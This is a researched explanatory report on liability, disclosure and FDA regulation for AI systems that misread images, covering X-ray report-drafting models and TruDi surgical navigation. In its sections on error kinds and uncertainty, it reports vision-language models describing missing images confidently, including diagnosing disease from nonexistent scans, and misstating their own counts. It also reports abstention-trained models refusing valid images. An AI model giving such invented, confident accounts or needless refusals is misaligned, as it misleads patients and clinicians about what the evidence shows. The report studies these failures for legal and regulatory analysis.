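# Liability and disclosure rules for AI systems that misread images

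## How AI misreads images and who can be held responsible

Image-reading AI systems produce statements about what a photograph, scan or video frame shows. Hospitals use them on X-rays, insurers on aerial photographs of roofs, rental companies on car bodies, schools on security footage, and blind people on whatever is in front of their phone. There are two kinds of system. A *detector* marks or scores items from a fixed list and writes no free text. A *vision-language model* (VLM) takes an image, usually with a question, and answers in words. Both sometimes make *perception errors*, which are wrong statements about what an image shows.

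When a perception error hurts someone, courts and regulators must decide who pays and who had a right to know about the risk beforehand. Most of the rules they apply are older than VLMs. Thirunavukarasu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Clinical artificial intelligence applications of vision-language foundation models* that VLM applications were not yet widely used in healthcare. It therefore matters which kind of system each rule was made for.

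### From pixels to words

*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes traditional computer-vision models as systems that take an image and output labels, boxes or masks (outlines of a region). Early detectors worked from a closed list of categories, and adding a category meant retraining the model (*Spatial Reasoning in Foundation Models*, 2025). A detector whose list contains only dents and scratches cannot report a missing wing mirror, even in a clear photograph. Detectors typically give each finding a confidence score, and the system raises an alert when the score exceeds a set threshold. A lower threshold catches more real damage but raises more false alarms. An identifiable person or company chooses the threshold, which becomes important once someone alleges carelessness.

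A VLM has three parts. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), which documents a family of open models, lists a vision encoder, a "merger" and a large language model. The arithmetic is easiest to follow in another open model, Gemma 3, whose image processing *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) sets out:

1. The encoder divides an image of 896 × 896 pixels into patches of 14 × 14 pixels. This gives a grid of 64 × 64, or 4,096 patches, and the encoder turns each one into a list of numbers.
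2. The system averages neighbouring patches until a grid of 16 × 16 remains. These 256 "visual tokens" are all that the language model receives of the picture. Each corresponds to a square of 56 × 56 pixels, and several characters of small print can fall inside one such square.
3. A linking layer converts the visual tokens into the numerical format that the language model uses for words.
4. The language model takes the visual tokens and the user's question as one sequence and generates the answer one word, or fragment of a word, at a time.

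Other models compress differently. Qwen3-VL merges four neighbouring features into one token and lets the number of tokens vary with the size of the image. The last step is common to nearly all of them, and a formula states it compactly:

p(answer | image, question) = ∏ᵢ p(wordᵢ | image, question, word₁, …, wordᵢ₋₁)

Each word thus depends on the image, the question and the words already written. A word can be probable because the image supports it or because similar sentences usually continue that way.

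A model can lose visual information in its encoder or at a later stage. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a model that calls a red traffic light green. The model may never have captured the red internally, or it may have captured it without using it in the answer. The researchers trained a probe, a small secondary classifier, to look for the right object and the right colour, material or shape inside two open models, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They estimate that the evidence was present in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's, with conservative lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%. Both models are small and no longer new, and colour is easier to detect than a hairline fracture. Still, the result weakens the defence that the user supplied a poor photograph, because in most of these errors the photograph apparently contained what the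 model needed.

### Kinds of perception error

The easiest error to picture is a model describing something that isn't there. In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (MLLM is another name for a VLM), Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) give the example of a model that describes an empty picture frame as holding a family photograph. Their example of a missed item is a description of a medicine that leaves out the warning label. A system can also miss things after it has already found something. In *ClinEdge*, Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026) tested seven leading systems on 32 real patient cases and concluded that the models "stop reading an image at the first finding". The group has company ties and the cases were chosen to be hard, so the test illustrates the pattern but doesn't measure how common it is.

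A wrong label gives a false name or property to something that is in the image, as when a model mistakes a cleaning product for shampoo. Errors about side or direction also count as wrong labels. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes a drawing of a fox looking to the left. Four models, given three tries each, answered every time that it was looking at the viewer. In a chest X-ray report, this type of error would put a collapsed lung on the healthy side.

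Misread text and numbers deserve their own category because a single character can matter so much. Chen and colleagues cite a "6mg" misread as "8mg". On every try, the four models in the fox test read the letters "cirto" in a comic-strip bubble as the expected word, "Grito" (Spanish for "shout").

The last kind is a confident answer from an unusable image, or from no image at all. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked the leading models of late 2025 visual questions without providing the images. On average, the models described the missing image more than 60% of the time, with no sign of doubt. When the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from medical images that did not exist, the answers leaned towards disease, including melanoma and heart attacks. In everyday use, a patient whose photograph of a mole fails to upload may still get a diagnosis.

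The remedy for that last kind is *abstention*, a refusal to answer because the image does not support an answer. Ordinary training does little to produce it, because the training data contain no blank or mismatched images and the model is therefore never penalized for answering questions about them. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, added such images to the training of ten open models, with a refusal as the correct response. Before this training, the models answered 45% to 88% of questions about blank or wrong images as if the evidence were there. Afterwards, they did so for 3% to 18%. Most of the remaining errors involved wrong images of the right type, such as another patient's scan. The models also began to refuse some good images, between 3.5% and 25% of them across four training runs of one model. Abstention is therefore feasible, but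 a court deciding whether a product should have declined to answer will need to know both how often the model answers without evidence and how often it refuses good images.

The relative frequency of these kinds of error is less clear. In *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had people mark errors in long conversations about images. Invented objects made up 62% of the errors, wrong attributes 20% and wrong relations between objects 15%. But the annotators marked only false statements, so the count includes few omissions. Many of the questions also rested on false premises designed to provoke inventions, and most of the models were small or old.

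### Why fluent text hides uncertainty

At each step of an answer, the language model computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary, and the software prints one word without its probability. The reader therefore cannot tell a "left" chosen at 51% from one chosen at 99%. *WasteBench* (2026) compares systems that locate rubbish in images. Newer detectors that accept text prompts return a confidence score with each box, whereas a vision-language model (VLM) writes the coordinates into its answer without a score. The benchmark could therefore discard detector boxes with confidence below 0.1, but it could not filter the VLMs' boxes this way.

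Longer descriptions make the problem worse because they mix solid and shaky statements in the same tone. Small changes in the wording of a question can also change the answer. When Chen and colleagues asked Gemini "Do they match?" about the clothes in an outfit, it answered that they did not really match. When asked "Do they go well with each other?", it called them a fairly standard casual combination.

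A model can read an image correctly and still summarise it wrongly. In *From Seeing to Reporting*, Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026) gave GPT-6.1 an artificial scene with 173 shapes. The model listed all 173 correctly but, in the same response, stated counts that add up to 188. Across 50 such scenes, it produced a perfect list 20 times, and in 19 of those the stated counts were wrong. Counting the list with ordinary software instead of using the model's own total cut the counting error by 71% to 84% for GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The gain was small on ordinary photographs with one type of object. For an organisation that counts many kinds of things in crowded images, though, this is an inexpensive precaution, and negligence claims tend to depend on whether the defendant took such precautions.

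### How often VLMs are wrong

How often AI models misread images depends on the task, so there is no single error rate. Su and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 2,876 questions that three people had each answered correctly without trouble. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 65.6%, where one right answer in three tries counted as solved. No model passed 27.5% on counting. In contrast, *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (Murlidaran and Eckstein, 2026) examined one-sentence descriptions of 200 images and found that models up to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 had almost stopped missing, mislabelling or inventing objects.

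The two results are compatible. Su and colleagues removed questions that models already handled well, and they warn that their scores do not estimate everyday error rates. Murlidaran and Eckstein told the models to leave out objects that did not help explain the scene, so a misread label would rarely have shown up. Current VLMs appear to be good at the gist of a picture but unreliable on counts, letters and directions, which legal disputes are more often about.

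Specialist images are harder for AI to read. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) reports a small test on chest X-rays in which the majority answer of three human readers was right 76.3% of the time, compared with 69.0% for Gemma-4-26B and 45.0% for Qwen3-VL-32B. The test had at most 80 questions, so the gap between the readers and Gemma could be due to chance. One reader scored only 58.8% alone.

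A high benchmark score also doesn't prove that a model uses the images. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model on the questions of a large chest X-ray benchmark with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat every leading vision-language model they compared and beat radiologists by more than ten percent on average. A vendor who cites a benchmark score as evidence that a product reads X-rays has to show that the score falls when the X-rays are removed.

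### What "90% accurate" means

Four rates describe a system that gives a yes-or-no result. *Sensitivity* is the share of real cases that it flags, and *specificity* is the share of healthy or undamaged cases that it does not flag. Both group cases by their true condition, which the person looking at a result does not know. The other two group cases by the result. The *false discovery rate* is the share of positive findings that are wrong, and the *false omission rate* is the share of "nothing found" results that are wrong.

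Suppose a hospital screens 1,000 scans, of which 10 show disease, with a system that has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| "Nothing found" | 1 | 891 | 892 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The system reads 900 of 1,000 scans correctly, so it is 90% accurate, but 99 of its 108 alerts are false, a false discovery rate of about 92%. Only 1 of its 892 all-clears is wrong, a false omission rate of about 0.1%. A system that never raised an alert would be 99% accurate but would miss every patient with the condition.

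The false discovery rate depends on how common the disease is. If 100 of the 1,000 scans showed disease, the same system would give 90 true alerts and 90 false ones, so half its alerts would be false. A rate measured in a specialist clinic is therefore a poor guide to the rate in a screening programme. Specificity matters most where real cases are rare. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) describes a language model that checks X-ray reports against image evidence with 97.7% sensitivity and 99.4% specificity, compared with 85.5% and 75.6% for a set of fixed rules. If 10 reports in 1,000 contained an error, about 38% of the model's flags would be false, compared with about 97% of the rules' flags. This assumes that the sensitivity and specificity figures hold outside the paper's test set.

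These rates are easy to compute for a detector, and moving its threshold improves one rate and worsens another. For a vision-language model, evaluators first have to split the free text into separate findings, and they can disagree about whether "possible early changes at the left base" counts as an alert.

### The parties

Under the EU's AI Act, the *provider* develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, while the *deployer* uses it in its work. A *professional user*, such as a radiologist or a claims adjuster, often handles the output for the deployer and may suffer from *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The *affected person* is the one about whom, or for whom, the system reads the image.

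In a hospital, the software company, the hospital, the radiologist and the patient are separate parties. Elsewhere, one person can fill more than one of these roles. A blind person who photographs a medicine bottle at home is both the user and the affected person, and no professional is involved. VLMs complicate responsibility further because the company that sells an app may have built it on another firm's general model. The seller is then the provider of the app, though the error may originate in a model that it can neither inspect nor retrain.

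### Four legal routes

**Negligence** is liability for failing to take reasonable care. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable person or company in that position, and thereby caused the harm. The defendant can be any of the parties, such as a provider that skipped testing, a hospital that set the threshold badly, or a radiologist who signed a report without looking at the scan. A wrong output does not establish carelessness, since the system that missed the one patient in the example above may have been well tested and carefully used. To prove causation, the patient must usually show that proper care would have caught the disease in time to matter. Negligence applies to VLMs fairly easily because it concerns the conduct of people and organisations, whatever technology they use.

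Under **strict product liability**, a claimant must prove a defect but not carelessness. In the United States, where this is mostly state law, the defect can be in the product's manufacture, design or warnings. Many states expect a claimant who challenges the design to show a reasonable alternative. For errors on blank or mismatched images, the claimant could cite the training method of Ahmed and colleagues. American courts have disagreed on whether software is a "product", but the EU's new Product Liability Directive includes it. An error is not automatically a defect, because a detector accurately advertised as having 90% sensitivity will still miss one case in ten. These rules mainly cover injury and property damage, so a homeowner who loses only money, through a higher premium, usually needs another legal basis for a claim.

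**Consumer-protection law** targets misleading claims. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive practices, and it expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive contains a comparable ban. An authority can compare the advertisement with the evidence without having to trace an injury to a particular misread image. A claim of "90% accurate" can be true and still mislead a school or clinic that takes it to mean that nine in ten alerts are right. The rules apply to both vision-language models (VLMs) and detectors, but an order against the company may bring an injured person no compensation.

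**Sector regulation** sets conditions for particular uses. Medical-device authorities, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), can require evidence before sale and collect *adverse-event reports*. These reports record that a device may have malfunctioned or contributed to harm, but they do not establish the cause. Insurance supervisors and railway authorities have their own powers. VLMs fit sector regulation least well. Device rules depend largely on *intended use*, meaning what the maker says the product is for, and a regulator can test a detector on each finding it is listed as detecting. A general-purpose VLM will answer a question about an X-ray even if its maker never offered it for medicine, and no test covers every question a user might type.

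### Who needs to know what

Disclosure has at least four audiences, and a notice that serves one may be useless to another. Before relying on an output, the user needs to know which images the system cannot read, whether it ever abstains, and how many of its alerts are wrong given how common the disease or damage is in their workplace. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for this information. Users who cannot check the picture depend on it most. In *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users*, Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues (2025) surveyed 106 people with visual impairments and found that they struggled to verify what AI systems told them.

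The *affected person* often never sees the AI system's output. A false discovery rate is of little use to a homeowner whose insurer declines to renew a policy. The homeowner could compare the insurer's photograph with the actual roof, but first has to learn that a machine read the image, what it reported, and how to dispute the finding.

A regulator needs error data from many deployers because a hospital that sees a single odd miss in a year cannot know that forty others saw the same one. Reports must also name the software version, because an update can remove one error and introduce another.

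A court needs a record of the specific event: the image, the output, the system version, and what the professional did next. For a detector, the record should also include the confidence score and the threshold. For a VLM, it should include the exact question and the full answer, because running the system again may not reproduce the answer the user read. Su and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra three times how many rings in a picture had a certain colour. It answered 56, then 78, then 121, when the correct number was 106.

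## AI that drafts X-ray reports: what the FDA requires

A radiologist who reads a chest X-ray usually dictates a report for the doctor who ordered it. Several companies have built vision-language models (VLMs) that write a first draft for the radiologist to edit and sign. In the United States, such a product needs permission from the FDA, which developed its rules for imaging software around programs that detect abnormalities.

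### Three designations and no known authorisation

The FDA has given at least three of these products a Breakthrough Device designation. Cognita Chest X-Ray received one in March 2026, reportedly the first for generative AI in radiology (Hall, 2026, *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA’s Breakthrough Device Designation*). Aidoc announced one for First Read in June, and Harrison.ai announced one for its drafting software on 27 November.

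A product with the FDA's breakthrough designation must still pass the ordinary review before its maker can sell it. Palmer (2026), in *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*, describes a programme of nearly 1,300 products. Their makers get regular contact with the agency, flexible trial design where appropriate, and priority in review. The FDA does not usually explain why a product qualified.

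In June, Palmer reported that the FDA had authorised none of the report-drafting tools, although radiology practices were already using some in research studies with ethics-board approval. Harrison.ai's November announcement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), says that its software "has not been cleared or approved by the FDA". No company appears to have announced an authorisation by early December. Harrison.ai also says that 16% of Breakthrough devices have been authorised. Some of the others are too new to have finished review, so the eventual share should be higher, but a hospital cannot treat the designation as evidence that a product works.

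The companies' evidence is early. Cognita reports an 18% gain in reading efficiency from preliminary data. In Harrison.ai's pilot study, drafts cut reporting time by 49%. In a separate internal test on 14 kinds of actionable finding, the drafts included on average 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed. These figures don't measure how often a draft invented a finding or left out something the radiologist would have caught alone. The time saving is also hard to interpret, because a radiologist who accepts a draft without checking it finishes sooner too. Hall (2026) notes that Aidoc acknowledges errors and automation bias as problems for generative reporting. Eun Kyoung Hong, a Stanford radiologist who has evaluated more than ten of these models, told Palmer that they are generally weak at measuring and precisely locating findings and can still hallucinate.

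### Why software that reads scans is a device

US law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. In 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act took some decision-support software out of that definition. The agency explains how it interprets the exclusion in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it reissued on 29 January. To qualify, the software must:

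1. not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a laboratory test or sensor;
2. display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline;
3. support or offer recommendations to a health professional without replacing that person's judgement;
4. let the professional review the basis for the recommendations, so that he or she does not rely mainly on the software.

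Software has to meet all four criteria, and a report-drafting VLM fails the first. Promising that a radiologist will review every draft does not change this, because review affects only the last two criteria.

The guidance includes an example close to these products, in which software takes a radiologist's written findings and proposes a summary for the report, including a specific diagnosis. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against such software as long as a professional reviews and finalises the text. If the same software analyses the image to produce the findings, it remains under full oversight. Bill Lotter, a researcher at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, told Carey, in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, that the treatment of text-only summaries reverses the FDA's 2022 position. Danzis and Dworkin (2026), in *What FDA Guidance Means For The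 Future Of Health Software*, caution companies that the FDA chose not to enforce the statute here but did not change its interpretation of it, so a later administration could reverse that decision.

The boundary therefore depends on the software's input, even where the output text and the possible harm are the same. A text-only tool can still summarise correct findings wrongly, as GPT-6.1 did in the counting test by Shi and colleagues. It might drop the "no" from "no sign of fracture", and the FDA will not have tested it for such errors. The main safeguards are the radiologist who signs the report and the hospital that chose the tool, and they are also the likely defendants in a negligence claim.

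### Patients who show their scans to a chatbot

The guidance treats most consumer products that read medical images as devices. A picture taken for another purpose becomes a medical image once software analyses it for a medical purpose, as when an app checks a mole in a holiday photo. The exclusion also covers only software for health professionals. An app that a company offers to patients for reading their X-rays is a device both because it analyses medical images and because it isn't for health professionals.

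A general chatbot can fall outside the FDA's medical device rules only if its maker does not intend it for any medical use. Under its regulations, the agency judges that intent objectively, so it can look past a disclaimer to the product's advertising, its design and the circumstances in which the company sells it.

The FDA's authority over products like ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, is contested. OpenAI says the product "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Health Can Understand Users’ Medical Data*. Yet its marketing showed users asking how to examine scans and lab results, according to Information Age's *Would you trust ChatGPT with your medical data?*. An article in the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) argues that a manufacturer cannot avoid FDA regulation merely by declaring what its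 product is for. A commentary in the National Law Review takes a narrower view of the agency's power, arguing that the FDA can act only if a company promotes or encourages the use of its chatbot for medical advice, not merely because the company knows about that use.

On either view, the advertising is important evidence. OpenAI would find it hard to reconcile its disclaimer with an advertisement in which a user uploads an X-ray and receives a reading, but it could more easily defend one in which the chatbot explains a radiologist's letter. The FDA has not drawn this distinction, and Danzis and Dworkin observe that its January guidance does not directly address medical chatbots for consumers. A patient may therefore get a confident answer about a scan from a product that the FDA has never reviewed for that purpose.

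### Three routes to market

Once software counts as a device, its route to market depends on its risk and on whether a similar device is already on sale. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) sets out the three legal classes. Class I devices need only general controls, such as registration. Class II devices also need special controls, which can include performance standards and surveillance after sale. Class III devices need premarket approval.

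| Route | Usual case | What the company must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A class II device that resembles one already on the market | "Substantial equivalence" to the existing device |
| De Novo classification | A new type of low- or moderate-risk device with no suitable comparison | That general and special controls can reasonably assure safety and effectiveness |
| Premarket approval | A class III device | Evidence that the device itself is safe and effective |

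Most image detectors take the 510(k) route. The FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices that way in 2025, according to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. Review can be fairly quick. The FDA received the application for Annalise Enterprise, a Harrison.ai detector that flags urgent scans, on 28 November 2025 and cleared the product on 3 March 2026 (FDA, 2026).

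In September 2026, DeepHealth's Chest XRay, a newer kind of detector, passed the same test. It runs on a foundation model, a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks. The software "detects and localizes suspected thoracic abnormalities" (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, 2026), including lung nodules and collapsed lungs (Hall, *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*, 2026). The clearance suggests that using a foundation model does not in itself prevent a product from being cleared. An evaluator can still test the software on each finding on its list.

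Sham Sokka, DeepHealth's technology chief, told Palmer that developers of drafting tools must now pay much more attention to specificity, because a draft could identify thousands of findings. For example, suppose a model can report 100 different abnormalities and has 99% specificity on each. If its errors are independent, about 63% of healthy patients will get a draft with at least one false finding (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9% specificity, the share falls to about 10%. Evaluators also have to check the location and severity of each finding and any stated change since the last scan. Cognita's chief executive, Louis Blankemeier, said that testing every finding separately "would be infeasible".

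If no marketed product drafts whole reports, a company will struggle to find one to compare its own with in a 510(k), and De Novo seems the more natural route. A narrower claim might bring a product closer to existing detectors. Aidoc's designation, for example, covers First Read for detecting and describing four life-threatening findings. Granting the first De Novo request would create a device type with its own special controls, and competitors could then seek clearance by comparing their products with that first one.

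The FDA route also affects whether injured patients can sue. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that premarket approval blocks many state-law claims over a device's safety. *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) had left such claims largely open for devices with 510(k) clearance. A patient harmed by a cleared detector can therefore usually still sue the manufacturer under state law.

### Labels and planned changes

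The most relevant FDA document on disclosure is the January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software, which covers a product's whole life, from design to monitoring after sale. In its labelling advice, the FDA asks manufacturers to disclose that the device uses AI, its inputs and outputs, how the model fits into the user's work, how well it performed and on which patients, and its known limitations. The FDA suggests a "model card", a short standardised summary, as one way to present this information. The guidance does not bind manufacturers, even in final form.

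This advice applies only partly to VLMs. A manufacturer can state a detector's sensitivity for collapsed lung in one line, but the label for a model that drafts reports would need separate rates for invented findings, missed findings and wrong locations, along with an explanation of how evaluators counted them. Hospitals and radiologists would also learn far more from such a label than patients, who will normally see the signed report and may not know that a model wrote the first draft.

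A significant change to cleared software normally requires a new submission to the FDA. A company can avoid this by including a *predetermined change control plan* in its original application, describing the changes it intends to make and the tests each must pass. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without another review. Qure.ai's chest X-ray detector received clearance with such a plan in February 2026 (Hall, 2026, *FDA Clears Emerging AI-Powered CXR Software from Qure.ai*). These plans suit companies that control their own models but are harder to write for a product that runs on another firm's VLM, because that firm may change the model in ways and at times the device maker did not foresee.

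### The petition to skip premarket review

Harrison.ai has also tried to shorten the process for detectors. In October 2025, it petitioned the FDA through the consultancy Rubrum Advising to exempt some radiology software from 510(k) review. The petition covered software that detects or diagnoses abnormalities and software that moves urgent scans up the queue. According to the Federal Register notice, the exemption would let a company that already had clearance for one product of the relevant kind launch others without a new submission. In exchange, the company would have to monitor performance after sale, train users and meet transparency conditions.

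The main argument for the exemption was about access. Carey, in *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, describes the petitioner's argument that companies offer American hospitals a much narrower range of AI findings than they offer in Europe, because each US application tends to cover a few tightly defined tasks. The petitioner also argued that radiologists would readily notice a change that made the software less safe, because they look at the images alongside the output. This mattered because the FDA's criteria for exempting a device include whether users can detect such changes before they cause harm.

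The FDA rejected the petition on 1 April 2026, less than three weeks before a 180-day deadline after which the law would have deemed it granted. As Carey recounts, the agency said one clearance does not prove that a company can competently develop its next product. It had reviewed every device it cleared under one detection code over several years and found that it had put each application on hold at some point, partly because of problems with performance tests or results. Many of those applications came from companies with an earlier authorisation. The agency also objected that manufacturers would judge for themselves whether their monitoring plans were adequate.

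The FDA responded to the point about radiologists as a safeguard by saying that the patient's true condition is often unknown when the software gives its answer. After a screening mammogram, a doctor may need a biopsy to tell a true alert from a false one. The petition concerned detection software, but the FDA's reply applies at least as strongly to drafted reports, whose makers rely on the same safeguard. A radiologist checking a draft has to compare each sentence with the image and also notice what the text leaves out.

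Most of the more than 45 public comments opposed the petition. The American College of Radiology (2026), which represents over 40,000 physicians and medical physicists, set out conditions in case the FDA granted it. Its members feared that hospitals would have to check the software themselves. Hospitals receive no dedicated payment for this work, and small ones may be unable to do it. Members also worried about how an exemption might affect the standard of care that courts expect of doctors. The public would lose the 510(k) summaries, currently the main public source of information on how a cleared device performs. The College wanted public model cards to replace the summaries, published monitoring results, and mandatory participation in an independent national registry. These proposals would be useful even if premarket review remained, since a registry would pool error data from many hospitals.

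### The August 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page paper with 26 questions for the public. The agency states on its web page for the paper that it is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change of policy. The agency also leaves open whether it has the legal authority to do what the paper discusses. Formal policy could take months or years, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The law firm notes that the FDA authorised the first predetermined change control plans around 2020, well before Congress wrote them into law. The FDA's first decision on a report-drafting VLM could likewise set practice before there is a formal policy.

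The FDA's discussion paper would rate the risk of each function of a product on two axes. The first is what the software does, which ranges from giving neutral information to directing someone towards an action, acting under supervision, and acting alone. The second is how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) relays some of the agency's examples. Advice to use hydrocortisone on poison ivy is low risk, while advice on whether chest pain needs an emergency visit is high risk, although both are only information. Adding "talk to your doctor" to an output that directs someone towards an action does not make it less directive.

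A draft that a radiologist reviews would probably sit towards the informational end of the first axis, but the risk of missing a collapsed lung would put it high on the second. Who reads the draft also matters. Hartford HealthCare told Palmer it plans to try First Read in emergency departments and intensive care units, where the doctor at the bedside may act on an X-ray before a radiologist has reported it. The FDA asks how the framework should treat tools for generalists and functions whose output users cannot check (Hall Render, *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight*, 2026). According to Covington, the paper leaves open which generative functions are devices and how positions on the grid relate to the three device classes or to particular amounts of evidence.

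**Competence.** Since nobody can test every possible input, the FDA is considering an approach modelled on how doctors are examined and licensed. The company would first run the finished product through benchmarks, for which Innolitics lists ten elements. Several address weaknesses of VLMs. Evaluators would repeat and rephrase questions to check that the answers stay the same, and count false confidence as a safety failure. They would also penalise a product for refusing too often, which matters for any model trained to abstain.

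None of the ten headings specifically covers whether an answer matches the image. That is a serious gap for a vision-language model that drafts reports, given how well Asadi and colleagues' text-only model scored. The benchmarks should include a run with the images removed or swapped.

Next would come "clinical confirmation", for which the paper describes five methods of increasing rigour:

1. tests on past patients' data;
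2. "shadow" use, in which the software runs on live cases but its output stays hidden from those giving care;
3. sessions with actors playing patients;
4. review of real cases by clinicians;
5. a prospective study.

Shadow use seems well suited to X-ray drafts. Evaluators could compare each hidden draft with the report the radiologist wrote independently, without exposing patients to the software's errors. Shadow use would not reveal automation bias, though, because the radiologist never sees the draft. Measuring that bias requires a study in which radiologists work with the software.

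The FDA suggests comparing open-ended outputs with either the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or a median clinician, and the choice could decide whether a product passes. In the small chest X-ray test described earlier, Gemma scored below the three readers' majority answer but above one of the readers alone. Such a model could fail against a panel and still match the median clinician. Digital Health Insights adds that it is unclear how an "average clinician" standard would fit with legal liability. A manufacturer could cite meeting that standard as evidence of reasonable care, while an injured patient could reply that an average overall score is weak evidence about the particular finding the software missed.

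The most disputed question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Monitoring could include repeating the benchmarks at intervals, having clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watching for declining performance, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

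Specialists had set out opposing positions before comments closed on 19 October. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review and so has an interest in the outcome, favours the trade and said it would file a comment. It argues that a premarket study tests one version of a model on one group of patients, whereas monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, is more doubtful, arguing that the FDA has offered a similar exchange in earlier guidance but has been reluctant to make it in practice, and that the new monitoring duties may require powers the agency lacks. Lenz also thinks the paper skips the prior question of how a manufacturer should specify what a product with variable outputs is supposed to do.

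The FDA's reasoning in April weighs against letting manufacturers defer too much testing until after sale. When the agency refused the exemption petition, it cited the limitations of postmarket monitoring, according to *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* in Becker's Hospital Review. Under the approach in the discussion paper, unlike the petition, the FDA would still review each product before sale, and the premarket results would serve as a baseline for later checks. Even so, some errors would surface only after they had reached patients. Hospitals would need to know which findings the manufacturer had not yet tested thoroughly. Adverse-event reports alone would be a weak substitute for planned sampling, because they depend on someone noticing that the software was wrong.

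**Master files.** Many device makers will build on another company's general model, and that company may not want to show them its training data or the model's known failures. The FDA therefore proposes voluntary "foundation model device master files". The model's developer would give the agency confidential information about the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its failures in healthcare and the developer's commitments to announce updates. Device makers could then, with permission, refer to the file in their own applications. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and device makers would still have to prove their products safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

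Participation may be low, and the FDA acknowledges that model developers have "limited incentive to disclose". The arrangement would help the agency more than anyone else. If a developer recorded in its file that the model tends to confuse left and right on X-rays, the hospital and the patient would not learn of it unless the device maker found the problem independently and put it on the label, or a court later ordered the developer to hand over its records.

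## Surgical navigation lawsuits and injury reports: the TruDi case

During sinus surgery, the tip of the instrument may be out of view and close to the brain, the eyes or a major artery. The surgeon therefore has less opportunity to check a navigation system than a radiologist has to check a drafted report against the X-ray. Two patients in Texas had strokes after sinus surgery and are suing over TruDi, a navigation system whose software uses AI to label anatomy on scans. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) gives the fullest public account of their cases and also examines injury reports about other AI devices.

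TruDi's AI marks known anatomical structures on a scan, much as a detector does, and is not a VLM. The same liability and reporting rules would apply to a VLM sold as a medical device, although some evidence would be harder to obtain.

### What the surgeon sees

The patient has a CT scan before the operation. During surgery, the system tracks a magnetic sensor in the tip of the instrument and displays the tip's position on the scan in real time, according to Innolitics's copy of a clearance summary for one TruDi instrument. The software has to line up the scan with the patient's head. If that alignment is off by a few millimetres, so are the positions on the screen.

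TruDi had been on sale for about three years when its seller, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added two AI features. The company announced them on 30 September 2021 (Acclarent, 2021). TruSeg labels structures on the CT scan, such as the eyes and the brain, so that the system can alert the surgeon when an instrument approaches one. TruPath calculates the shortest valid path that does not cross bone (Acclarent, 2022).

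On this description, the AI interprets the scan and the sensor locates the instrument. If TruSeg misplaced the edge of a structure, which would be a perception error, the alert might come late or not at all, and the patient could be injured. If the alignment was wrong, the screen could mislead the surgeon and lead to the same injury, even though TruSeg had labelled everything correctly.

### Reports before and after the AI

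Before TruDi gained AI features, the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one patient injury. Since then it has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. According to the reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Cerebrospinal fluid leaked from one patient's nose, a surgeon punctured the base of another's skull, and two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery.

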